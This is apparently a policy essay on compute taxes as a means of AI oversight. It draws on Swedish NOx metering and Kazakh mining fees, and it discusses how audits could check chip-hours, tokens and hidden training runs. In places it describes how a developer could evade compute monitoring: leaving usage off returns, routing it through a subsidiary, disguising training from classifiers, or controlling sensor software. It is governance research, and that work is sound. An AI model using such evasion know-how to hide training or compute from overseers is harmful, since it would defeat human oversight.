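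A buyer of AI services would also need to know whether the supplier trained its model with at least 10^25 operations, because the definition covers only such models. A bank cannot work this out from a chatbot's answers, so it would have to ask the developer. The rule might therefore lead developers to tell their large customers which models had crossed the threshold, although the form would not require the number of operations.

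The IRS would have little to match the reports against, because the main tax return would list a supplier's shares rather than its sales. The reports would be most useful for catching a supplier that falsely claimed to fall below the $200 million limit. If ten customers each reported buying $35 million of AI services from it, its receipts would have to be at least $350 million.

A buyer would get no credit for filing, so it would comply mainly to avoid a penalty. The bill would apply the tax code's ordinary penalties for information reports, which are a few hundred dollars for a late or incorrect form. If a company deliberately ignores the rule, the penalty is generally 10% of the amount it should have reported, so hiding a $1 billion purchase would generally bring a $100 million penalty. Congress could make evasion easier to detect by requiring sellers to report the same transactions. It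 could also add boxes to the form for the number and type of chips, the chip-hours and the location of the data centre, so that the reports would record compute as well as spending.

### When one company owns the chips and the model

Suppose the compute provider and the AI developer in the VAT example merge. The new company buys $100 million of chips and sells $250 million of subscriptions. It owes $25 million of VAT less a $10 million credit, or $15 million, the same total the two firms paid before merging. The government loses no revenue, but the merger eliminates the $160 million invoice for chip time.

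Google is already close to this position. It designs AI chips, owns data centres, trains the Gemini models and uses them in its own products. Invoices from manufacturers, builders and utilities would still show that it was adding capacity, but not that it had moved 100,000 chips from serving customers to training a new model. The Sanders bill would make a company split off its AI business, but that business could keep both the chips and the models, so invoices still wouldn't show such a move.

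Under American excise law, a manufacturer that uses its own taxable product instead of selling it generally owes tax as if it had sold it. A compute tax could treat a developer's internal chip-hours the same way, which would require the developer to count and report them. Senator Wyden's deemed receipts follow similar reasoning.

VAT rules on self-supply would help less. They are mostly for businesses that could not have reclaimed the VAT on an outside purchase, such as a bank that develops its own software, since banks usually cannot reclaim all the VAT they pay. An AI developer that sells taxable subscriptions could normally reclaim any VAT charged on its own chip time, so the charge would raise no revenue.

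If the chips and the model belong to different companies in the same group, there should at least be a contract between them. Tax authorities can also replace an artificially low price with an arm's-length price, the price unrelated companies would have agreed. Suppose one subsidiary sells another the example's 240 million chip-hours at 50 cents each, when the market price is $2. A 10% tax would raise $12 million at the group's price and $48 million at the market price. To defend its price, the group would need records of the type of chip and the hours supplied, which a safety body would also find useful. But many VAT systems let related companies register as one taxpayer and ignore sales between them, so a compute tax meant for oversight would have to forbid this.

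These rules can make a company pay tax on its internal use, but they cannot provide an independent report of that use. The token tax proposed by Irwin and colleagues has the same problem. They want the compute provider to check the developer's token count, and they say the same requirements would apply when one company is both, so Google, for example, would be checking its own figures.

### What an exemption for business customers would remove

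Irwin and colleagues would exempt business customers, following Korinek and Lockwood's argument against discouraging investment in AI. In the three-firm example, this exemption would cover both the chips and the chip time. A 10% tax on the subscriptions would still raise $25 million, but the compute provider and the developer would owe no tax on their purchases and so have no credits to claim. Only the sale to consumers, where the paper trail is weakest, would be taxed.

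The paper trail would shrink further if some of the subscribers were businesses. Suppose businesses bought $150 million of the $250 million in subscriptions. The developer would owe $10 million on the $100 million it sold to consumers and could leave its business customers off the return. It would also have a reason to describe some consumers as businesses, and those consumers would have no reason to object if they paid less.

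A VAT charges tax on business inputs but lets the buyer reclaim it, so the inputs end up untaxed and the government still has a record of the sale. The business subscribers would pay $15 million and reclaim it, and their invoices would identify the developer. However, some firms would claim credits for tax that nobody had paid, a common fraud in VAT systems. Credits would also be awkward under a tax on tokens alone. A law firm that buys tokens would charge no token tax on the legal advice it sells, so the government would have to send it a refund.

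The government could instead exempt business sales but require sellers to list them. The EU does something like this for trade between its member countries. A seller of goods usually charges a business customer no VAT but reports the customer's VAT number and the total value of the sales. A similar list for compute would preserve most of the information about who buys from whom. But the list's accuracy would not affect either side's tax bill, and a government could require the same list without taxing compute at all.

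## Emissions and crypto-mining charges: did the tax create useful meters?

The strong claim for a compute tax needs support from cases in which a charge led to measurements that governments did not already have. Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides, introduced in 1992, is a good example. Kazakhstan's fee on electricity used by cryptocurrency miners, introduced in 2022, is the closest thing to an existing compute tax, but its record is more mixed.

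### Sweden's meters

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) form when fuel burns, and they damage lungs, soil and water. Sweden set individual limits for large boilers and furnaces in 1988 but soon found they would not cut emissions enough. Parliament then added a charge of 40 kronor per kilogram of NOx, about $7 at the time. *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009) describes how the charge worked.

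Sweden's NOx charge needed meters because officials can't reliably estimate NOx emissions from fuel purchases. They can estimate sulphur emissions this way, since almost all the sulphur in smoke comes from the fuel. NOx emissions also depend on the temperature, pressure, air supply and shape of the combustion chamber, so two plants could burn the same oil and emit quite different amounts. Sweden therefore required every plant in the scheme to measure its NOx continuously and have the equipment calibrated each year.

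Measurement cost each plant between 140,000 and 193,000 kronor a year, which explains why the scheme left out small plants. At the average emission rate in 1992, a plant that produced 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of useful energy a year would have paid about 814,000 kronor before any refund. A plant that produced 5 GWh would have paid about 81,000 kronor, less than the cost of measuring. The scheme at first covered about 200 plants, each producing at least 50 GWh a year. As meters became cheaper, the government lowered the threshold to 40 GWh in 1996 and 25 GWh in 1997, which raised the number of plants covered to about 400. Smaller plants and exempt industries such as cement and oil refining still accounted for most of Sweden's NOx from fixed combustion sites.

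The government kept less than 1% of the money to run the scheme. It returned the rest to the same plants in proportion to the useful energy each produced. Suppose the scheme contained only three plants, each producing 100 GWh:

| Plant | NOx emitted | Charge | Refund | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 kg | 0.8 million kronor | 1.2 million kronor | Gains 0.4 million |
| B | 30,000 kg | 1.2 million kronor | 1.2 million kronor | Breaks even |
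| C | 40,000 kg | 1.6 million kronor | 1.2 million kronor | Loses 0.4 million |

A plant gained if it emitted less per unit of energy than the average. The refund weakened the incentive to cut emissions only slightly. If a plant emits one kilogram less, it saves 40 kronor, but the pool of money to refund also shrinks by 40 kronor, and the plant loses its share of that. If it produces a fraction *s* of the scheme's energy, its net saving is:

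40 × (1 − *s*) kronor

Each plant in the example has a third of the energy, so it would save about 27 kronor. In the real scheme, no owner had more than 12% of it, so even the largest saved about 35 kronor.

The refund made the charge politically possible. Large plants competed with smaller ones that paid nothing, so a charge of this size without a refund would have put them at a serious disadvantage. *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience* (Höglund Isaksson, 2006) argues that polluters resist a refunded charge less, so a government can set it high enough to affect emissions. France introduced a NOx charge in 1990 and spent the revenue on subsidies for cleaner equipment and research. Worries about competitiveness kept the French charge at about 1% of the Swedish level.

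### What the meters did and what the price did

Average emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the first three years. Between 1992 and 2007, they fell from 407 to 205 kilograms per GWh. Total emissions stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year because more plants joined and the energy they produced rose by 77%.

The best evidence on the meters comes from a survey of 114 plants in the scheme's first five years. About a third of the NOx reduction cost the plants nothing or very little. Operators were already adjusting the combustion process constantly, and with a meter they could see how each adjustment affected NOx. The plants seem to have used up these cheap options before buying equipment.

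The other two thirds cost money, and a meter alone gives a company little reason to spend it. Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues (2015) found in *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* that the scheme significantly increased the use of equipment that removes NOx after combustion. Most plants also ended up well below their legal limits, which the limits alone would not have encouraged.

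Crediting the meters with one third of the fall and the price with two thirds would be too simple, because operators needed measurements to make the cheap adjustments but might not have made them if emitting NOx had been free. The French charge had no measurable effect on emissions, but France neither required continuous measurement nor charged a high price, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of measurement from the effect of price.

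Plants with the same kind of meter and the same charge also responded differently. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner compared each sector's emissions with a predicted level, below which further cuts would have cost more than the charge. Energy companies averaged 289 kilograms per GWh, slightly better than the predicted 300. Chemical and food plants averaged 235, well above the predicted 100. This was probably because energy was a side issue for a food company, while the energy companies were publicly owned and selling energy was their main business.

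Sweden might eventually have had many of these meters without the charge, because from November 2002 EU law required continuous measurement at combustion plants with more than 100 megawatts of thermal input. But those plants produced only about 40% of the energy in the Swedish scheme. The charge therefore brought meters about ten years earlier and to many more plants, which is good evidence that a tax can create monitoring.

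### Kazakhstan's fee on mining electricity

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that make trillions of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the winners receive new coins. By 2021 Kazakhstan had more Bitcoin mining than any country except the United States. In January 2022 a huge blackout hit Central Asia, and the Kazakh authorities blamed mining.

A new fee had come into force that month. PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan* says the first rate was 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour and that companies that only host other people's machines do not owe it. For 2023 the government introduced a sliding scale. The Astana Times reported that it would run from 1 tenge on expensive electricity to 25 tenge on the cheapest.

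According to Unicase's *Taxation of Mining and Cryptocurrency Circulation in Kazakhstan. Part II* (2026), the general rate is now 2 tenge per kilowatt-hour, a little under half a US cent. Miners pay 1 tenge for renewable power or power they generate themselves. Since 2026 they can owe 25 tenge if they have no meter or a faulty one. A 10-megawatt site that ran all year would owe about 175 million tenge ($390,000) with a working meter and 2.2 billion tenge ($4.9 million) without one. This gives miners a strong reason to keep their meters working, but the authority would still have to estimate the consumption of a site without one, and it can't penalize a site it doesn't know about.

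Kazakhstan collects a lot of other information about miners. A law that took effect in April 2023 made mining a licensed activity, according to the National Bank of Kazakhstan's *Regulation of the digital assets market*. Most miners join pools, which combine the work of many machines and share out the coins. Pools must tell the tax authority each month how they divided the coins. Valiyeva's *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners* reports that 78 companies are registered, with 35 running their own data centres and 43 putting their machines in someone else's. The state register lists more than 465,000 machines, according to Ак Жайык's *Казахстанские майнеры добыли 7,2 тысячи биткоинов за три с половиной года*.

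A safety body would find a similar register of AI companies, sites, machines and output useful. But the licensing law produced most of the crypto-mining register, and the fee could have existed without that register.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. Accredited pools reported about 2,300 bitcoins in 2025, roughly 1.4% of the world's new coins that year. If each of the 465,000 registered machines made 100 trillion guesses a second, an ordinary speed for a model a few years old, together they would have done about 5% of the world's Bitcoin computing. Some machines may be idle, broken or gone, and others may run only at night, when the grid has power to spare. Some may also earn coins that no accredited pool reports. An official can't determine which explanation is right from the register and the pool reports.

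This kind of check is easy for Bitcoin because its output is countable and anyone can work out how many coins a given amount of computing should earn on average. AI has no publicly known relationship like this between computing and output.

### Revenue and unregistered miners

Miners in Kazakhstan paid 22.4 billion tenge (about $50 million) in taxes in 2025, up from 9.9 billion in 2024, according to government figures reported in *Сколько налогов заплатили майнеры в Казахстане за прошлый год* (Белоусова, 2026). These totals cover every tax that miners pay, and Valiyeva reports that most of the revenue since 2023 came from VAT on imported machines, so the electricity fee has raised only a modest amount. Neighbouring Kyrgyzstan's mining tax raised 53 million soms (about $600,000) in 2024, 43% less than in 2023, according to 24.kg's *Budget receives only 53 million soms in cryptocurrency mining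 tax in 2024*.

Kazakhstan's early figures suggest that the fee missed a great deal of mining. ForkLog's *Kazakhstan's miners paid $6.7 million in taxes for 2022* puts the taxes paid for that year at 3.07 billion tenge. If all of it came from the fee, miners declared about 3.07 billion kilowatt-hours, which is an average load of 350 megawatts at most. Over three days in February 2022, inspectors in four regions shut down 34 illegal sites with a combined load of 202 megawatts, more than half the declared national average, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. The inspectors came from the energy ministry and the police, and nothing in the government's announcement indicates that tax returns led them to the sites.

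Some electricity suppliers in East Kazakhstan took part in the fraud, although suppliers should be a good independent check on miners because they can see which customers use a lot of power. Orda.kz's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* describes power companies that secretly sold miners electricity meant for households and public services, making 9 billion tenge in illegal profit over two years. A compute provider that reported on its customers would face a similar temptation if the customers paid enough.

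Many legal miners left or closed. Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Is Shifting from Restricting Cryptocurrency Mining to Its Developing* reports the head of the industry's association as saying that the number of registered miners fell from 195 in 2022 to 55 in 2024. In a 2023 letter quoted by CoinGeek, miners said the country's share of world mining had dropped from 14% to 4% in a year, and they blamed taxes. They had an interest in blaming taxes. The government had also limited their electricity, required licences and made them sell 75% of their coins through approved exchanges, so the fee was only one of several reasons to leave.

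Until 2025, licensed miners could only mine, and could not install AI servers in the same data centre. Miners disliked this rule, but it made the electricity meter more informative, because all the electricity used at a site went to mining or supporting it. The government has since dropped the rule, so an inspector at a mixed site now has to find out how much electricity each activity used, as at a data centre that combines AI with web hosting.

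In summer 2026 the government began offering miners an incentive to accept closer supervision. *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (Kemelova, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme that gives large miners long-term contracts for electricity at a capped price. In exchange, they hand over a share of their coins, which Valiyeva puts at 10% after electricity costs. A miner must own a data centre of at least 150 megawatts at a single address, and every machine must meet a minimum speed. The scheme has only 300 megawatts available, enough for two sites of the minimum size at full power. It is too new to judge, but low-priced electricity could have the same effect on Kazakhstan's miners as the refund had on Sweden's boiler operators.

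### American attempts to count mining electricity

The US government tried to learn about the same industry first through a tax and then through a survey. In March 2023 President Biden proposed an excise tax on crypto-mining equal to 30% of the cost of the electricity used, phased in over three years. Miners would have had to report how much electricity they used, what type it was and what it was worth. The tax would have applied to anyone who mined, whether on owned or rented machines, and officials would have estimated the cost of electricity that miners generated themselves. Congress did not pass the tax in 2023, or after Biden proposed it again in 2024, so no miner filed a return under it.

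The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, already had general authority to collect data from energy users. In January 2024 it obtained emergency approval for a compulsory survey of 82 mining companies. It roughly estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity, a range wide enough to show why it wanted better data. The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in February, arguing that no emergency justified skipping the usual public comment. A judge temporarily blocked the survey the next day. A week later the EIA agreed to end it, destroy the answers it had received and use the ordinary procedure if it tried again.

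A reporting duty written into a tax statute would probably have survived this lawsuit, since the miners objected to the way the agency had approved the form. But the agency could also have avoided that objection without a tax, by following the ordinary procedure. The survey also collected some answers, while the tax never got through Congress.

Official surveys of data centres have had more success in Europe. EU rules adopted in 2024 require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year to a European database. Many operators failed to report in the first round, and the public sees only combined figures. In 2026 the EIA began pilot surveys of data centres in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia, as a step towards a national survey. None of these efforts collects information about what the computers are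 doing.

### A tax that followed a permit system

Unlike Sweden's charge, the American excise on ozone-depleting chemicals, which began in January 1990, came after the government had started measuring what it wanted to control. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had given allowances to the few companies that made or imported the main chemicals. Those companies had to report how much they made or imported to show that they stayed within their limits.

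The limits made the chemicals scarce, so the producers stood to make large profits from higher prices. The excise took part of those profits. The tax on each pound was a base amount multiplied by a factor for how much the chemical damaged ozone. In 1994 it was $4.35 on a pound of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, and $43.50 on a pound of halon 1301, a fire-fighting gas ten times as destructive. The permit system used the same kind of weighting, so the tax authority did not have to invent a scale.

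The tax did add some information. It applied to imported goods made with the chemicals, such as electronics cleaned with them, and to stocks dealers held when the rate rose. Manufacturers could buy a chemical tax-free if they would use it up in making something else, but they had to give the seller a certificate saying so. When smugglers began bringing in cheap CFC-12 for car air conditioners in the mid-1990s, the IRS worked with the EPA and customs officers to catch them, and prosecutors could charge them with tax evasion as well as illegal importing. The tax had also made smuggling more profitable, although the shortage would have encouraged some of it anyway.

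This is good evidence for the weak claim about a compute tax, because the excise helped enforce a permit system that had already defined the harmful substances and identified the main companies.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The Swedish meters worked so well partly because they measured the harm itself, and a kilogram of NOx from one chimney was much the same as a kilogram from another. Kazakhstan's fee also suited its first purpose reasonably well, because the government was worried about strain on the grid and the meter measured the power that miners took from it. An electricity tax on data centres can measure that strain equally well. But any compute meter is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, just as a record of fuel purchases is a poor guide to NOx emissions. Fuel records work for sulphur, but NOx depends too much on what happens during combustion. Testing the finished model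 would be the equivalent of putting a meter in the chimney.

The condition that there be few sites holds fairly well for AI, at least for the largest training runs. The example run from earlier would need 140 megawatts, and a country has far fewer sites of that size than Sweden had boilers in its scheme. Metering would also cost little compared with the run's $480 million of chip time, so a government would not have to leave out small sites to save money, as Sweden did. But a developer can split its work among several sites or rent chips abroad, whereas a Swedish heating plant had to stay near the homes it heated. A threshold for AI should therefore apply to each developer's total use across all its sites, and the authority would need to know who each site's customers are.

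Companies would also need a reason to accept the meter. A Swedish-style refund needs a common unit of output and many participants with small shares, and AI has neither a good unit nor many large developers. Kazakhstan's methods are easier to copy. A government could charge a much higher rate on computing that no approved meter records, or it could make metering a condition of something developers badly want, such as a faster grid connection. The second method would probably work better on companies that are short of power, and it would not need a tax.

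AI developers would gain less from meters than Swedish plant operators did. Before 1992, many operators did not know how much NOx a small adjustment would save, and some of the best early results came from learning this. An AI developer already tracks its chip-hours closely because they are among its largest costs. It would therefore learn little from a compute meter, and almost all of the benefit would have to come from how the government used the readings.

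## Checking the returns: what a compute audit can and cannot establish

Auditors can check meter readings against other records, as the IRS does with fuel. For a compute tax, the main records would be chip invoices, electricity bills, the compute provider's logs and the developer's own training records.

### An audit of the example run

The training run in the earlier example used 100,000 chips for 100 days, which came to 240 million chip-hours and about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Suppose the developer rents the chips and leaves a quarter of this work off its tax return. It declares 180 million chip-hours and 2.6 × 10^26 operations, which saves it $12 million under a 10% tax on chip time. The return alone would not reveal the omission, because the two false figures together still imply the expected utilisation of 40%.

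The chip maker's invoices show that the provider bought 100,000 chips for the site. In 100 days they could have run for 240 million chip-hours, so 60 million are missing from the return. The electricity bill makes it unlikely that the chips were idle or broken during those hours, as the developer might claim. The site used 336 gigawatt-hours (GWh), and the declared chip-hours account for only 252. If an idle chip and its share of the building draw 0.4 kilowatts, 60 million idle chip-hours would add 24 GWh. That leaves 60 GWh unexplained, so the chips were probably in use during the missing hours.

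The provider's logs should show who was using the chips. They might list all 240 million chip-hours under the developer's account, or put the missing 60 million under a subsidiary that filed no return. They might also show that an unrelated customer used the 60 million, in which case the developer's return was right and someone else owes the tax.

If the developer must accept the higher figure for chip-hours, it can still defend its count of operations by claiming that utilisation was only 30%. The auditor would then need to know the model's size and how much text it was trained on. If the model uses 1 trillion parameters for each token, 2.6 × 10^26 operations correspond to about 43 trillion training tokens and 3.5 × 10^26 to about 58 trillion. The developer's training records should show which token count is right, although the developer wrote those records itself.

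| Records compared | What a gap could reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip invoices and chips at the site | Chips that the owner moved or resold | Repairs and late deliveries |
| Chips at the site and declared chip-hours | Use left off the return | Idle or broken chips |
| Electricity and declared chip-hours | Busy chips that the developer called idle | Other equipment, or extra cooling in hot weather |
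| Provider's logs and declared chip-hours | Use under another company's name | Different billing periods |
| Chip-hours and declared operations | Understated training | Low utilisation, or repeated operations |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that a developer declares as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. Unless the law specifies whether repeated operations count, a gap of that size between the declared and measured totals may come from a disagreement about what to count.

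Someone has to visit the site to compare the invoices with the chips there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends checking the serial numbers of a random sample, and a fairly small sample is enough. If 5% of the chips are missing, the chance that 60 randomly chosen serial numbers include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Inspectors should also check that the machines work. A 2026 indictment cited in the paper alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas after shipping the real servers to China.

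Inspectors visiting a declared site can find that chips are missing, but they can't find a site that nobody declared. They also need an up-to-date inventory to check against, which export records don't provide because they list shipments rather than what is in a building now. A compute tax could require owners to keep such an inventory. The US government already requires this of foreign data centres approved to receive advanced chips under its validated end-user programme, and also requires them to report twice a year.

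### How much has to add up

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar exercise, a version of compute accounting, for checking whether countries comply with an AI treaty. An inspector measures all the compute at a site and checks that declared uses account for a high share of it. If little is left over, there was no room for a large secret training run.

Even a small share of unaccounted chip-hours could hide a training run that matters for oversight. At the example's speed and utilisation, a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 2.9% of what the example run used. An auditor who had accounted for 97% of the chip-hours would have done well by the standards of a tax audit, but could still have missed a model that EU law presumes to pose a systemic risk. The unpaid tax on that model would be about $1.4 million, against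 a correct bill of $48 million, and a busy tax authority might reasonably decide not to pursue it.

The problem gets worse as the company gets bigger. A developer with a million such chips has 8.76 billion chip-hours available a year, and the entire example run would use less than 3% of them. Yearly totals are therefore a poor way to look for a single hidden model at a large company. The auditor would need records of individual jobs and a way to tell which were training.

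### Telling training from inference

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies verify the identity of their largest AI customers. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a later paper with Heim as lead author, describes what a provider's records could show about those customers' work.

A customer can hardly falsify the provider's billing records. Providers also record the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip is, but they normally cannot see the customer's code, data or model.

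These records may be enough to recognise a large training run. Such a run keeps tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns but send little to the outside world. A model that serves customers has to exchange data with them, and its load usually rises and falls with demand. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that customers declare what they are doing, that software compare each declaration with the records, and that staff follow up the unclear cases. The paper likens this to selective tax audits, in which an authority examines the returns that seem most suspicious.

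The classifiers available in 2024 were accurate in the laboratory, but the paper gave reasons to doubt that they would do as well in a commercial data centre. Their developers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of machine. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports tests of a classifier on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200. The classifier takes one reading a second from sensors built into every chip, which measure things like power, temperature and memory use. It never reads the customer's data. It identified training correctly 98.2% of the time, but was less accurate, sometimes much less, when the researchers disguised the training as something else.

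A provider could take more readings over the weeks that a training run lasts, but this probably wouldn't remove the remaining errors. The classifier was about as accurate with 5 seconds of data as with 30, so its mistakes probably come from jobs that look like a different kind of job however long they are measured.

Readings from the chip's own sensors also pass through software that the machine's owner controls. This matters mainly when a developer reports on its own data centre, and little when a cloud company checks a customer. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a sensor that the auditor would own. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From these recordings, they could distinguish training, inference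 and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. Training stands out mainly because each update of the model's parameters causes a recognisable dip in power.

An auditor could trust this evidence more than the company's own logs. But the experiment covered a single chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect real use to require access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. That would be similar to having a resident excise officer in a distillery.

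Even a perfect classifier would reveal little about a model's purpose. It could show that a company was training a model, but training one to predict protein shapes might look the same as training one to find software flaws. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference, because much of the computing in reinforcement learning is used to generate text, which is inference. If inference were taxed at a lower rate, developers would have a reason to dispute where training ends and inference begins.

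### Three stages for auditing tokens

The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would need a different kind of audit, because a token leaves fewer traces than a chip-hour. They want compute providers to run the audit in three stages, each used only if the one before it fails.

In the first stage, the provider would check the developer's reported token count against its own usage logs, without access to the model. The developer has an incentive to overstate token use to customers, to earn more, and to understate it to the government, to pay less tax.

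Most research so far concerns the customers. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test in which an auditor sends a series of requests and checks for statistically implausible token counts. The test detected dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers, with a less than 5% chance of accusing an honest one.

Reasoning tokens are harder to check because the customer pays for them but normally sees only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a single request to an OpenAI model that used 2,624 of them. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that they often outnumber the tokens in the answer by more than ten to one, so most of the tax base could be invisible to the customer. An auditor who has to respect the company's secrets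 cannot read the full reasoning either. According to *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), the auditor has to judge without it whether the reported number is reasonable and whether the tokens contributed to the answer.

Sun and colleagues' method checks the count of hidden tokens. The company uses a program chosen by the auditor to turn each hidden token into a string of numbers, then combines all the strings into one short code. It gives the auditor this code first, so if it changes the tokens later, the code will no longer match. The auditor then asks for a few of the strings at random, checks that they fit the code, and tests whether they are related to the surrounding reasoning and the final answer. The method caught up to 94.7% of attempts to inflate the count.

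A tax authority has the opposite worry, that a company will report too few tokens, and the method is much weaker against it. The fingerprints show that the counted tokens exist, but not that the company has counted every token. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to what a tax auditor needs. The company that runs the model and the broker that sends it a customer's request both sign a record when the model accepts the request. An auditor then matches every signed record to exactly one receipt. A record without a receipt means that someone left a request off the bill. The auditor rejected all 1,600 false bills in one set of tests, and the system slowed the service by less than 6%.

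That works because at least two parties hold a copy of the record. When a developer uses its own model to write its own code, there may be no second party and no bill. The token audit is therefore weakest on internal use, which is also the hardest use for a safety body to observe directly.

If the outside check fails, the second stage replaces the company's figure with a standard one. Irwin and colleagues take the idea from Norway's petroleum tax. Oil companies often sell crude to their own subsidiaries at prices they choose, so Norway taxes them on a "norm price", which a public board sets at what independent buyers would have paid. For AI, a commission would publish the average number of tokens each type of model uses per request. Suppose the norm is 1,000 tokens, and a company reports 100 billion requests averaging 600 tokens each. The authority would tax the company on 100 trillion tokens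 instead of 60 trillion.

The comparison with oil makes this proposal look better than it is. Norway assumes only the price, and oil companies still have to measure how many barrels they produce. A token norm would assume part of the quantity, the average number of tokens per request, and the company would still report the number of requests. The average would also be hard to set, because the same model may use a few hundred tokens on one question and hundreds of thousands on another. Irwin and colleagues suggest basing it on usage data from AI companies, the same companies that would pay the tax. A norm could protect the government's revenue, but a safety body could not use it to find out how much a company had really used its models.

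In the third stage, the company has to give an outside auditor enough information about how its model generates text to confirm the count. Irwin and colleagues call this a backstop, since companies would object to revealing their intellectual property. But they admit that the first two stages are unsolved problems, so for now an authority that wanted a reliable count would have to start with the third. This is a mixed result for oversight, because the audit would put an outsider in contact with the model itself, which no other tax audit would, but only to count tokens.

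### Which tools are ready

Two surveys by the computer scientist Samar Ansari rate the technology that such audits would use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, covers 20 tools for monitoring and controlling chips, and *Beyond Training*, from September, covers 20 for monitoring and controlling models in use.

| Tool | Readiness in 2026 | Use in a compute audit |
|---|---|---|
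| Cloud billing records | Deployable now | Chip-hours for each customer |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough estimates | A check on whether chips were busy |
| Site inspection | Deployable now | Serial numbers and working machines |
| Counts of tokens, including reasoning tokens | In production at all four vendors surveyed | The starting figure for a token tax |
| Chip register and location checks by software | Near-term | Who holds chips, and where |
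| Certificates from a sealed part of the chip, showing which model ran | Near-term | A check on the type of model |
| Operation counters that resist tampering | Needs research | A direct measure of operations |
| Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research | A check on declared training runs |

Everything needed for a tax on chip-hours is in the top half of the table. A tax on operations would have to rely on estimates for years. Of the tools that are nearly ready, the location check may be the most valuable to an auditor, because it is cheap and does not depend on anyone's paperwork. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The April survey cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost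 less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

*Beyond Training* rates 20 tools for checking models in use and finds that 15 rest on technology that vendors already sell, but this means only that the technology exists. Token counts, for example, come from the vendors themselves. None of the 20 tools would be adequate if the organisation running the model had the resources of a state and wanted to deceive the auditor.

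An audit that assumed deception from the start would be much more demanding. The April survey describes the top level of a four-level scale for AI audits that Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed. This level would involve short-notice inspections, tests that destroy sample chips, and continuous monitoring for signs of deceit. They say it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A compute audit in the next few years would therefore be good at catching carelessness and ordinary tax evasion, but much less good at catching a company determined to hide a model.

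### Who picks the auditor

An auditor with good tools may still have reasons not to use them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own private auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants.

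Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. According to their reports, 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For the plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other technicians to repeat some measurements, and in the second year paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

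The experiment combined these changes, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from independence and how much from the repeat measurements or the bonus. A government that copied only the central fund might get a smaller effect. Still, the results give good reason to worry about auditors who depend on the companies they audit.

A weakness of Irwin and colleagues' plan is that it gives the audit to compute providers, whose income comes from the developers they would be checking. A large AI developer can be worth billions of dollars a year to its provider. Anthropic and OpenAI also invited their own outside assessors. Tax inspectors are more independent because the taxpayer neither selects nor pays them.

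Governments may still need private auditors because they lack staff. Avellar and Grunewald argue this about the Commerce Department's export control bureau, which they say has a small budget and outdated technology. They suggest that the bureau accredit private auditors, though no system for this exists yet. A compute tax could use the same auditors on the Gujarat model, with the authority assigning them at random and paying them out of the tax. Repeat checks of serial numbers and electricity use would be easy to arrange. Random assignment would be harder, because few people outside the industry know how to audit a cluster of 100,000 chips.

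### What a tax auditor would not ask

Suppose the auditor of the example run finds the missing 60 million chip-hours and traces them to a subsidiary. The auditor now knows who was computing, in which building and how much. If the provider classifies its customers' work, the auditor also knows that the subsidiary was training something. At 40% utilisation, the missing chip-hours were enough to train a separate model using about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, more than eight times the EU's threshold. The company pays the $12 million with interest and a penalty, and the auditor closes the case without anyone having tested the model.

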